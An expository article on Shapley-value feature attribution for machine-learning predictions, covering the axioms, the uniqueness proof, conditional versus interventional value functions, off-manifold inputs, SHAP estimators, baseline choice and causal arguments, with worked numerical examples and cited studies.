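# Where Shapley credit fails: feature attribution when features interact or are redundant

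## The Shapley value and how it is applied to a prediction

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s, and economists and political scientists used it to divide costs and measure voting power. It is now also one of the most popular ways to explain a machine-learning model's output. Here the contributors are the model's input features, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure, and the joint result is the model's prediction. The rule gives each feature a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed.

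People want such numbers because the models in common use are hard to read. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, which anyone can look up. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a large ensemble of decision trees or a neural network performs too many operations to be read this way. They also mention legal pressure, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give notice when they turn someone down.

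Most Shapley attributions come from SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named in 2017. Much of its appeal rests on a theorem that exactly one rule for dividing credit satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The theorem is about games, so applying it to a model requires deciding what counts as the model's output when only some of its features are available. Much of the trouble with Shapley credit comes from that decision.

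### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. A coalition $S$ is any set of players, and $v(S)$ is the amount it achieves without the others, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The description contains no moves or strategies. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that the theory takes as given what each group can obtain and addresses what each member should receive. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The problem is to decide how much the company should pay each employee, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

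The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is the natural starting point for assigning credit, but it usually depends on $S$. For example, a salesperson adds little to a company with nothing to sell.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, illustrate the difficulty of dividing credit with a game between three players, A, B and C. Alone they achieve 1, 2 and 4. A and B together achieve 3, A and C achieve 5, B and C achieve 7, and all three achieve 8. Crediting each player with the average value of the coalitions that include that player gives A 4.25, B 5 and C 6, a total of 15.25 when there is only 8 to share. This rule can also raise A's credit when only B has improved. A adds exactly 1 to every coalition, but if B became more productive, so that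 every coalition with B in it achieved 3 more, A's credit would rise from 4.25 to 5.75.

Shapley's rule avoids both faults. Let the players enter a room one at a time, credit each with whatever $v$ gains at that moment, and average over all the orders in which they could have entered. Three players have six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 5 |
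| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2.5** | **4.5** |

Every row adds up to 8, so the averages do too. B adds 2 when it comes before C and 3 when it comes after C. Each happens in half of the orders, so B gets 2.5. A gets 1 and would still get 1 if B improved.

Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, because only the set of earlier arrivals matters and not their sequence. Grouping them gives the usual formula:

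$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \omega_s\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad \omega_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $s$ is the number of players in $S$. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $s!$ orders, the remaining players can arrive after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ orders, and all $n$ players can arrive in $n!$ orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each single player and 1/3 for joining the other two. B's Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, as in the table.

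### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is a pleasant story, but one could tell others. The case for this particular average is that it follows from four axioms. Each began as a condition on payments among people, and each has a counterpart for a model. For the counterparts, take $v(S)$ to be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in $S$, minus the prediction one would expect from knowing none. (There are two standard ways to make this exact, which come further on.)

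Efficiency requires the payments to add up to $v(N)$, so the employees share the whole profit. For a model, the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Machine-learning papers call this property completeness or local accuracy. It lets someone draw the scores as bars that build up from the average prediction to the actual one.

Symmetry means that two players receive equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Serrano gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where passing a law takes 51 votes. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one each. Any two of the three largest parties form a majority, so these three are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite their different numbers of seats. Similarly, two features are interchangeable if learning either one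 would shift the expected prediction by the same amount, whichever other features are already known.

The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. In Serrano's parliament the one-seat parties are null players, since a large party with all three of them still has only 49 votes. For a model, a feature scores zero if learning it never shifts the expected prediction. This is a condition on $v$, not on whether the model uses the feature, and under one of the two usual value functions a feature can be null in one sense but not the other.

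Additivity requires that when the same players take part in two games, what each player receives from the combined game equals the sum of what they receive from each game. If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, a feature's score for the large model is therefore the sum of its scores for the small ones. This is very convenient for ensembles of trees. Additivity is also the axiom least clearly about fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple, and critics have objected to how it treats features that act jointly.

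The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Serrano reports that Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and a condition called marginality. Marginality means that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same amount in both. Anyone who finds additivity arbitrary can therefore start from marginality instead, which looks more like a principle about what players deserve.

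### Why only one rule satisfies them

The uniqueness proof is short, and it also shows how the Shapley value divides credit for joint effects. It uses unanimity games, which are especially simple. In the game $u_R$, a coalition has value 1 if it contains every member of a fixed set $R$, and 0 otherwise. An example is a vault that opens only when everyone in $R$ has turned a key.

The axioms determine each player's share in such a game. Anyone outside $R$ is a null player and gets 0. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1. Each member therefore gets $1/|R|$. If the vault holds $c$ instead of 1, each member gets $c/|R|$.

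Any game at all is a weighted sum of unanimity games. To find the weights, start with single players and work upwards: the weight $a_R$ is what $R$ achieves beyond the weights of all the smaller sets inside it,

$$a_R = v(R) - \sum_{T \subsetneq R} a_T .$$

There is one weight for each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions, and this recipe settles them one by one. Additivity then makes a player's value in the whole game the sum of that player's values in the pieces:

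$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{a_R}{|R|} .$$

So at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. One can check directly that averaging over orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

In the game of A, B and C, the weights are 1, 2 and 4 for the single players, 1 for the pair B and C, and 0 for everything else. B and C achieve 7 together, which is 1 more than the sum of the 2 and 4 they achieve separately. They split the extra 1 equally, so B gets $2 + \tfrac12$ and C gets $4 + \tfrac12$.

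Weights can also be negative. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considers a market in which a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. The game has weight 1 on each of the two matching pairs of owners and weight $-1$ on all three together, because a second right glove adds nothing. The owner of the left glove gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ of a dollar, and each owner of a right glove gets $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$. Being replaceable greatly reduces a player's share under this rule, but not to zero. Shapley contrasts this with a competitive market, where the price of the glove in oversupply would fall to zero.

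The equal split within $R$, which matters a lot for feature attribution, comes from symmetry alone. When several players produce something that none of their subgroups could, the numbers $v(S)$ contain no information about who was more responsible, so the rule divides the amount evenly. This may be fair among people who have agreed to the rule, but that doesn't mean it describes how a model works.

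### How the rule came to models

Shapley described the rule in a 1951 RAND memorandum, *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*, and published it in 1953. According to Krell's *The Work*, a set of summaries by a mathematician who knew Shapley at RAND, the memorandum begins with three-person games and works up to the general case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Shapley value*, lists three original axioms, because Shapley stated efficiency and the null player condition as one.

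Statisticians arrived at the same average while studying regression with correlated predictors, where the share of variance that a predictor explains depends on which others are already in the equation. If the predictors have a natural order, one can add them in that order and record what each contributes. If they don't, Kruskal suggested in 1987 averaging over all orderings. Kruskal averaged the proportion of the still unexplained variance that each predictor accounts for when it enters. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had earlier averaged the plain gain in explained variance, which gives the Shapley value of a game in which $v(S)$ is the variance that a regression on $S$ explains. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) made the connection explicit and proposed using the Shapley value to address the unstable coefficients that correlated predictors produce.

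*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) extended the use of the Shapley value from a whole regression to one prediction of an arbitrary model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were responding to methods that mask one feature at a time and observe the output. In the expression "1 OR 1", the result is still certainly 1 if either value is hidden, so these methods wrongly assign no influence to either value.

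Their remedy was to look at every subset of the inputs. If both values are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. If either or both are known, it is 1. Every non-empty coalition therefore raises the expected result by 1/4, and the Shapley value gives each input 1/8. In an earlier version, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had retrained the classifier for each subset of features. In 2010 they left the classifier unchanged and averaged its output over possible values of the hidden features, and they sampled orders at random instead of going through them all. They defined a feature's contribution as an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, and then proved that this is the Shapley value, rather than starting from the axioms.

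Datta and colleagues arrived at nearly the same sampling scheme in 2016 as part of a broader framework, Quantitative Input Influence. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that six existing methods, three of them with no stated link to game theory, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. They proved that only the Shapley value gives such a sum while satisfying three properties: local accuracy, missingness (a feature marked as absent from the input gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall. The proof relies on Young's version of the uniqueness theorem.

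This theorem did a great deal for SHAP's reputation, but it applies only once someone has fixed a value function. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), restates it with that assumption spelled out and notes that the choice of value function remains open and has consequences. Two analysts using different value functions can both satisfy every axiom and still report different scores for the same prediction.

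### Two value functions

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling in values for the features outside $S$. Here $x$ is the record whose prediction needs explaining, $x_S$ is the values in $x$ of the features in $S$, $X$ is a record drawn at random from the data, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. Two ways of filling in the missing values are by far the most common in practice.

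The conditional value function averages the model's output over records that agree with $x$ on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

The interventional value function, also called marginal, holds the known features at their values in $x$ and fills in the others from records drawn without regard to them:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,]$$

Suppose the model scores loan applicants and $S$ contains only income. The conditional version averages the predictions for applicants who have the same income as the person whose prediction is being explained. The interventional version takes every applicant in a reference sample, replaces their income with this person's, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the resulting predictions. The reference sample is called the background data, and a single record from it is called a baseline. Some methods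 use just one baseline. "Interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not anyone's actual income.

In both versions, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction and $v(N)$ is $f(x)$. The definition of a game requires $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which can be met by subtracting the average prediction from every $v(S)$. This doesn't change any marginal contribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, then assumed that the features are independent to make it computable. The two formulas agree under that assumption, and making it in code means using the interventional formula.

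These scores are local, meaning that each applies to one prediction. The same feature can raise the output for one applicant and lower it for another. A global score describes the model over a whole dataset. One can get a global score by averaging the sizes of many local scores, or by defining a different game in which $v(S)$ is a quantity for the whole dataset. The regression game, in which $v(S)$ is explained variance, is an example of the second approach. Gevaert and Saeys list several others, including Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the output, and SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance. These games can rank features differently. For example, a feature may change individual predictions a lot without making them more accurate, so it has large local scores but receives little credit for performance.

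### What KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute

The formula has a term for every coalition. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and thirty have more than a billion, so in general nobody evaluates it in full. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for use with any model, exploits the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution of a regression. One looks for the additive function $\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ that lies closest to $v(S)$ in weighted squared error, where a coalition of size $|S|$ has the weight

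$$W(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces an exact fit there and so guarantees efficiency. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random and estimates the interventional value function from background data, so its scores vary somewhat from run to run. TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, but it uses their structure to avoid sampling. Chen and colleagues describe two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the interventional scores exactly for a given set of background records, in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of records. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data and approximates the conditional scores, though only roughly. Where a tree splits on a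 missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Both versions handle an ensemble by adding up the scores of its trees, as additivity allows. "SHAP values" reported for the same trees may therefore be either interventional scores or approximate conditional ones.

### A linear model with independent features

There is a setting in which none of these choices matters and the scores are hard to fault. Take a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, let the features be independent, and write $\mu_j$ for the mean of feature $j$. If only the features in $S$ are known, the expected prediction is

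$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j .$$

When feature $i$ joins, $w_i\mu_i$ gives way to $w_i x_i$ and every other term stays put. The marginal contribution is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ for every coalition, so the average over orders is the same number:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Suppose a model predicts a household's yearly heating cost in euros as 50, plus 8 per square metre of floor, minus 30 per point of insulation rating, plus 50 per occupant. The average home has 100 square metres, a rating of 5 and 3 occupants, so the average prediction is 850. A home with 130 square metres, a rating of 7 and 3 occupants gets a prediction of 1,030. The floor area scores $8 \times 30 = 240$, the insulation scores $-30 \times 2 = -60$, and the number of occupants scores 0. These scores add up to 180, the difference between this prediction and the average. The number of occupants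 affects the model's output, but it scores 0 here because a local score reflects only how this home differs from the average.

(Lundberg and Lee's own statement of the linear result gives the base value as $b$. That is correct only if the terms $w_j\mu_j$ happen to sum to zero. In general the base value has to be the average prediction, here 850 and not 50, or the scores will not add up.)

Measuring from the mean also keeps the score from depending on which value is coded as zero. A simpler local score, $w_i x_i$, multiplies the coefficient by the value and so compares each feature with zero. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender scores 0. If the data instead code men as 1, and the coefficients are adjusted to keep every prediction the same, his gender scores $-10$.

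Because the model is linear, a feature makes the same contribution to every coalition, so weighting the orders differently would not change the result. Independence is needed only for the conditional value function. It ensures that the known features carry no information about the missing ones, so the expected value of each missing feature stays at $\mu_j$. The interventional function never uses such information, so for a linear model it gives $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ however strongly the features are correlated, whereas the conditional function can give a different result when they are correlated.

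## Leaving a feature out: impossible inputs or credit for unused features

When features are correlated, the conditional and interventional value functions can give different scores for the same prediction, and each has a serious fault. Conditional scores can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Interventional scores never do this, but computing them requires running the model on records that do not occur in reality and are sometimes impossible.

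A model with two features is enough to show both faults. It outputs the first feature, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The record to explain is (1, 1). Its prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the scores have to add up to 1.

### Two sets of scores for one prediction

Two features make four coalitions, and the value functions give the same values for three of them: $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. They differ only on $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when we know only that $x_2 = 1$.

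The conditional function averages $x_1$ over the records in which $x_2$ is 1. For standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, that average is $\rho x_2$, which here is 0.8. The interventional function instead pairs $x_2 = 1$ with values of $x_1$ from the whole population, and their average is 0. A feature's score is the mean of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

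| Value function | $x_1$ first | $x_1$ second | Score of $x_1$ | $x_2$ first | $x_2$ second | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.8 | 0 | **0.4** |
| Interventional | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for any linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with two such features. The first is

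$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\left(x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2\right) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1,$$

and swapping the subscripts gives the second. With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the unused feature scores $0.4\,x_2$ and the used one scores $x_1 - 0.4\,x_2$. The record (0, 1) therefore gets scores of $-0.4$ and $0.4$, even though the only feature the model uses is exactly average.

The conditional scores still satisfy the Shapley axioms. The null player axiom is a condition on $v$, and it doesn't require a zero score for $x_2$ because learning $x_2$ changes $v$ from 0 to 0.8. But the scores violate a similar condition on the model, that a feature should score zero if changing it never changes the model's output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this condition Dummy. The paper computes conditional scores on data from 442 diabetes patients,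 for a linear model that uses only three of the ten available features. The other seven all receive non-zero scores.

A feature's conditional score can even fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $100x + y$ and three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101, but the score of $y$ falls from about 16 to about $-8$. The score is higher at (1, 0) because $y = 0$ occurs only together with $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 raises the expected output a lot.

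There is also the matter of which features to count as players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted five-year mortality from US health survey data with a linear model of age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. Its interventional score was zero. When they listed it as a player for the conditional scores, it received credit and the scores of the other features shrank. The small example behaves in the same way: $x_1$ scores 1 if it is the only player and 0.6 if $x_2$ joins. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that nothing in the method determines which features belong on the list. (An exact copy of a feature is the extreme case.)

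### Running the model on records that cannot exist

The interventional scores of 1 and 0 are probably right for this model, but much of the average behind $v(\{2\})$ comes from off-manifold inputs, which are combinations of values that hardly ever occur in real data. Among real records with $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so it falls below $-1$ in about one record in 740. The interventional function draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where about one value in six is below $-1$.

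Some combinations are impossible rather than rare. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model whose features include age and whether the person has a driving licence. To explain the prediction for a licensed driver, the method may combine the driver's licence status with the age of a ten-year-old from the background data. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with an engineered feature, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. To find $v(\{1,2\})$, the method keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and takes $x_3$ from another record. If the record being explained is (1, 2, 2) and the other record has $x_3 = -0.5$, the model receives (1, 2, $-0.5$), where $x_3$ is no longer the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

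A model that returns $x_1$ gives a sensible output for any input. But a random forest or a neural network learns only from its training records, and its output for inputs unlike those records depends on how that type of model extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied the consequences for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across records and measures how much the model's error grows. This method relies on the same kind of spliced record, though it isn't a Shapley value. They note that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender requires predictions for pregnant men.

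Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the correct ranking was known. Features $x_1$ to $x_5$ all had a weight of 1, and the largest weights were 1.2 for $x_9$ and 1.5 for $x_{10}$. With 2,000 records and independent features, linear models, random forests and neural networks all led to the correct ranking. They then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9. With the forests and networks, these two features now ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$ as well. The ranking from the linear models was still correct, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model. In a variant with up to 5,000 records, more data removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

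To see why, they trained forests on an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, with $x_2$ again strongly correlated with it. A decision tree predicts by sorting a record into a leaf and returning the average outcome of the training records there. Almost no training records combine a large $x_1$ with a small $x_2$, so any leaf covering that combination must also cover a region that has data. Depending on the splits, both features may be large in that region, or both may be small. Changing $x_2$ alone can therefore change the forest's prediction a lot, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

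Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, or shuffling it only among records that are similar in other respects. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also attribute the flaw to extrapolation and propose three restricted designs in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. These remedies apply to measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. When scoring features for a single prediction, the direct equivalent of restricted shuffling is the conditional value function, which again gives credit to unused features.

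### Agreement on real data does not fix the scores

More data or a better model won't necessarily remove the problem of extrapolation, as a limiting case shows. When the correlation rises to 1, so that $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ give the same output for every record that can occur. No test on real data could tell them apart. Yet at (1, 1), the interventional scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 under $f$, and 0 and 1 under $g$.

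The difference comes entirely from records off the diagonal. To find $v(\{2\})$ for $f$, the interventional function runs the model on $(X_1, 1)$ for various values of $X_1$, but of these records, only (1, 1) exists. The conditional function averages only over real records, where $f$ and $g$ agree. It gives $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ for both models, so each feature scores 0.5.

The interventional scores can be much further apart than this. Take the models

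$$h_c = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

where $c$ can be any number. The term in brackets is zero for every real record, so all these models make identical predictions on real data. Their interventional scores at (1, 1) are $1 - c$ and $c$. With $c = 100$, that is $-99$ and $100$. Agreement on real data fixes the sum of the scores and nothing else about them.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out more generally that any exact relation among the features can be written as an expression that equals zero on all real data. Adding that expression to a model changes its interventional scores but none of its predictions on real data. They also showed that the effect is large for ordinary networks and real data. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with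 a penalty on any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Averaged over the data, the interventional score for sex fell to zero while the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar, a difference that matters greatly when auditing a model for discrimination.

A defender of the interventional choice can reply that $f$ and $g$ are different functions. One uses the first input and the other uses the second, and the scores correctly reflect this. On this view, the scores describe the function as written, including its behaviour on inputs it will never receive. This position is coherent, but it makes the scores depend partly on behaviour that neither the training data nor any test on real records has checked.

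The same example shows that no method, whatever its value function, can produce scores with all three of these properties: they depend only on the model's behaviour on real data, an unused feature gets zero, and they add up to the prediction minus the average. Because $f$ and $g$ agree on real data, the first property gives them the same scores. The second then requires both features to score zero, since $f$ does not use $x_2$ and $g$ does not use $x_1$. But the third requires the scores to add up to 1. Scores from the conditional value function lack the second property, and scores from the interventional one lack the first.

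### Staying on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues argue for giving up the second. Their clearest evidence comes from an artificial outlier-detection task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a standard type of outlier detector, classified every record correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest scores.

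With very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level tested, two-thirds were. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate throughout. The interventional explanations went wrong because splicing records creates outliers. Half of the normal records have readings near 0 and half near 1, so filling the gaps in one record with values from another often produces a record with both. The forest flags this mixture as an outlier, even if neither original record was one.

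This test counts a score as correct if it identifies what is unusual about the record. Someone who only wanted to know how the forest responds to its inputs could reject that standard, but people usually run an outlier detector to find out what is odd about a record, and for them the interventional scores were often wrong.

Frye and colleagues also show what the conditional scores measure when the model is very good. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of an outcome given all the features, then averaging it over the unknown features gives the true probability given only the known ones. A feature's credit then reflects how well it predicts the outcome. They checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and averaged the gain in accuracy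 from adding each question. The results matched the conditional scores of the original forest. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is supposed to approximate conditional scores, roughly followed the interventional ones instead. (As Kumar and colleagues point out, it can't give credit to a feature that none of the trees uses, because the trees contain no information about it.)

The drug data made this check easy because many people gave identical answers. With continuous features, the conditional function is hard to estimate by averaging over records that match on the known features, because a record may have no exact match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a record is unique, knowing any one feature leaves only that record, so every non-empty coalition gets the full prediction and all features receive equal credit. In the small example, this estimate would give 0.5 and 0.5 instead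 of 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the correlation. Averaging over similar records helps, but they found that the scores for the diabetes model changed with how similar the records had to be.

Frye and colleagues offer two other methods. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features with plausible values. The other trains a surrogate, a second network that predicts the original model's output from whichever features are available. On images of handwritten digits, the mean squared error in estimating the model's output from partial inputs was 0.0448 for splicing, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the surrogate. The true conditional function minimises this error by definition, so the error measures how well each method estimates that function, not whether it is the right function to estimate.

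Outside artificial data, such estimates usually can't be checked directly because the true conditional expectations are unknown except in very simple cases, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey of algorithms. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) supports conditional scores but lists the need to model these expectations as a disadvantage relative to interventional scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, provides recent evidence of this difficulty. They compared eight variants of Shapley scores on risk data such as credit and fraud records, and trained a fast network to reproduce each variant. The networks picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for interventional scores and 63% of the time for conditional ones.

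### Unique for each game, not for each model

The theorem that only one rule satisfies the Shapley axioms takes the value function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi's main point is that each value function turns the same model into a different game, with its own unique Shapley value. Each row of the table above therefore gives the unique Shapley scores for $f = x_1$ at (1, 1) under that row's value function. Some papers still cite uniqueness without this qualification. For example, *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by conditional expectations and then presents the resulting scores as uniquely characterised by the axioms.

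Sundararajan and Najmi's response is to put the axioms on the model and not on $v$. They propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single baseline record $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

They prove that, for a given baseline, this is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions on how the scores relate to $f$, including Dummy, symmetry and linearity (a version of additivity). Another is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores. The last main condition, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its score. The conditional scores for $100x + y$ violated this condition.

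This is an improvement on citing Shapley's theorem, but it doesn't rule out every other method. Sundararajan and Najmi show that replacing demand monotonicity with a condition called proportionality makes Integrated Gradients the unique method. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the record. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, a baseline of (0, 0) and the record (5, 1), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Baseline Shapley also mixes values from the record and the baseline, so it has the off-manifold problem too. For an image with an all-black baseline, it runs the model on copies of the image with some pixels blacked out.

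The theorem also doesn't determine which baseline to use. In the small example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives $x_1$ a score of 1, and a baseline of (2, 1.5) gives it a score of $-1$, because the record is now below the baseline. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that an average record, which may seem neutral, gives yes-or-no features values that nobody has. In an image, a pixel that matches the baseline can't get credit. The usual workaround is to average the scores over many baselines from the data, which gives the interventional scores again. These depend on the choice of background data and on which records are randomly sampled.

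Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in having to choose. A lender explaining a refusal could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest comparing an older man's predicted mortality with that of other older men. Comparing someone with similar people is a different question from comparing them with the whole population, and each question has its own correct scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that anyone who publishes scores should also report the assumptions behind them.

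### Causal arguments and the purpose of the score

The best-known argument that one value function is the correct one comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may cause one another in unknown ways, but we know that the numbers cause the output and do not cause one another. For example, someone can type in a different income without changing the age on the form.

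Under this view, an input's contribution is what happens to the output when one sets that input to a given value. Setting inputs is written $do(X_S = x_S)$ in causal inference, to distinguish it from observing that $X_S = x_S$. It breaks the link between those inputs and the person's characteristics and leaves the other inputs distributed as before, so the expected output is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. This is the interventional value function, and one can compute it without knowing what causes what in the outside world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's software computes the correct quantity, even though their theory calls for the conditional function. Lundberg and Lee assumed independence as a shortcut for estimating that function, so on this account better estimates of it would make SHAP worse.

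Their experiments are weaker evidence than their argument. They compared both kinds of score with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which they treated as the true attribution for linear models. This is algebraically the same as the interventional score, so the conditional scores were bound to do worse whenever features were correlated.

Rozenfeld extends the causal argument to criticize conditional scores. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the small example, crediting the features in causal order gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets 0.2. Averaging the two cases gives 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$, exactly the conditional scores. Rozenfeld argues that the conditional method is therefore unsound, because it treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. The interventional method's problems,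 by contrast, are supposed to be practical ones of sparse data and poor extrapolation.

The argument works if the scores are meant to be causal, but proponents of the conditional choice need not accept that they are. Knowing $x_2$ helps someone predict the model's output, and the conditional score measures that help without implying that $x_2$ causes anything. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where neighbourhood stands in for race, as a case in which people want to detect this kind of indirect dependence. The interventional method's problems also seem more than practical, because when $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, no amount of data will include a record in which they differ.

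Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". They illustrate the first with a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each type of score and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ranking. This is almost guaranteed, because resetting a feature in a logistic regression changes the log-odds of default by exactly its interventional score. But it does show that conditional scores can badly mislead someone who wants to know which inputs drive a particular model's output.

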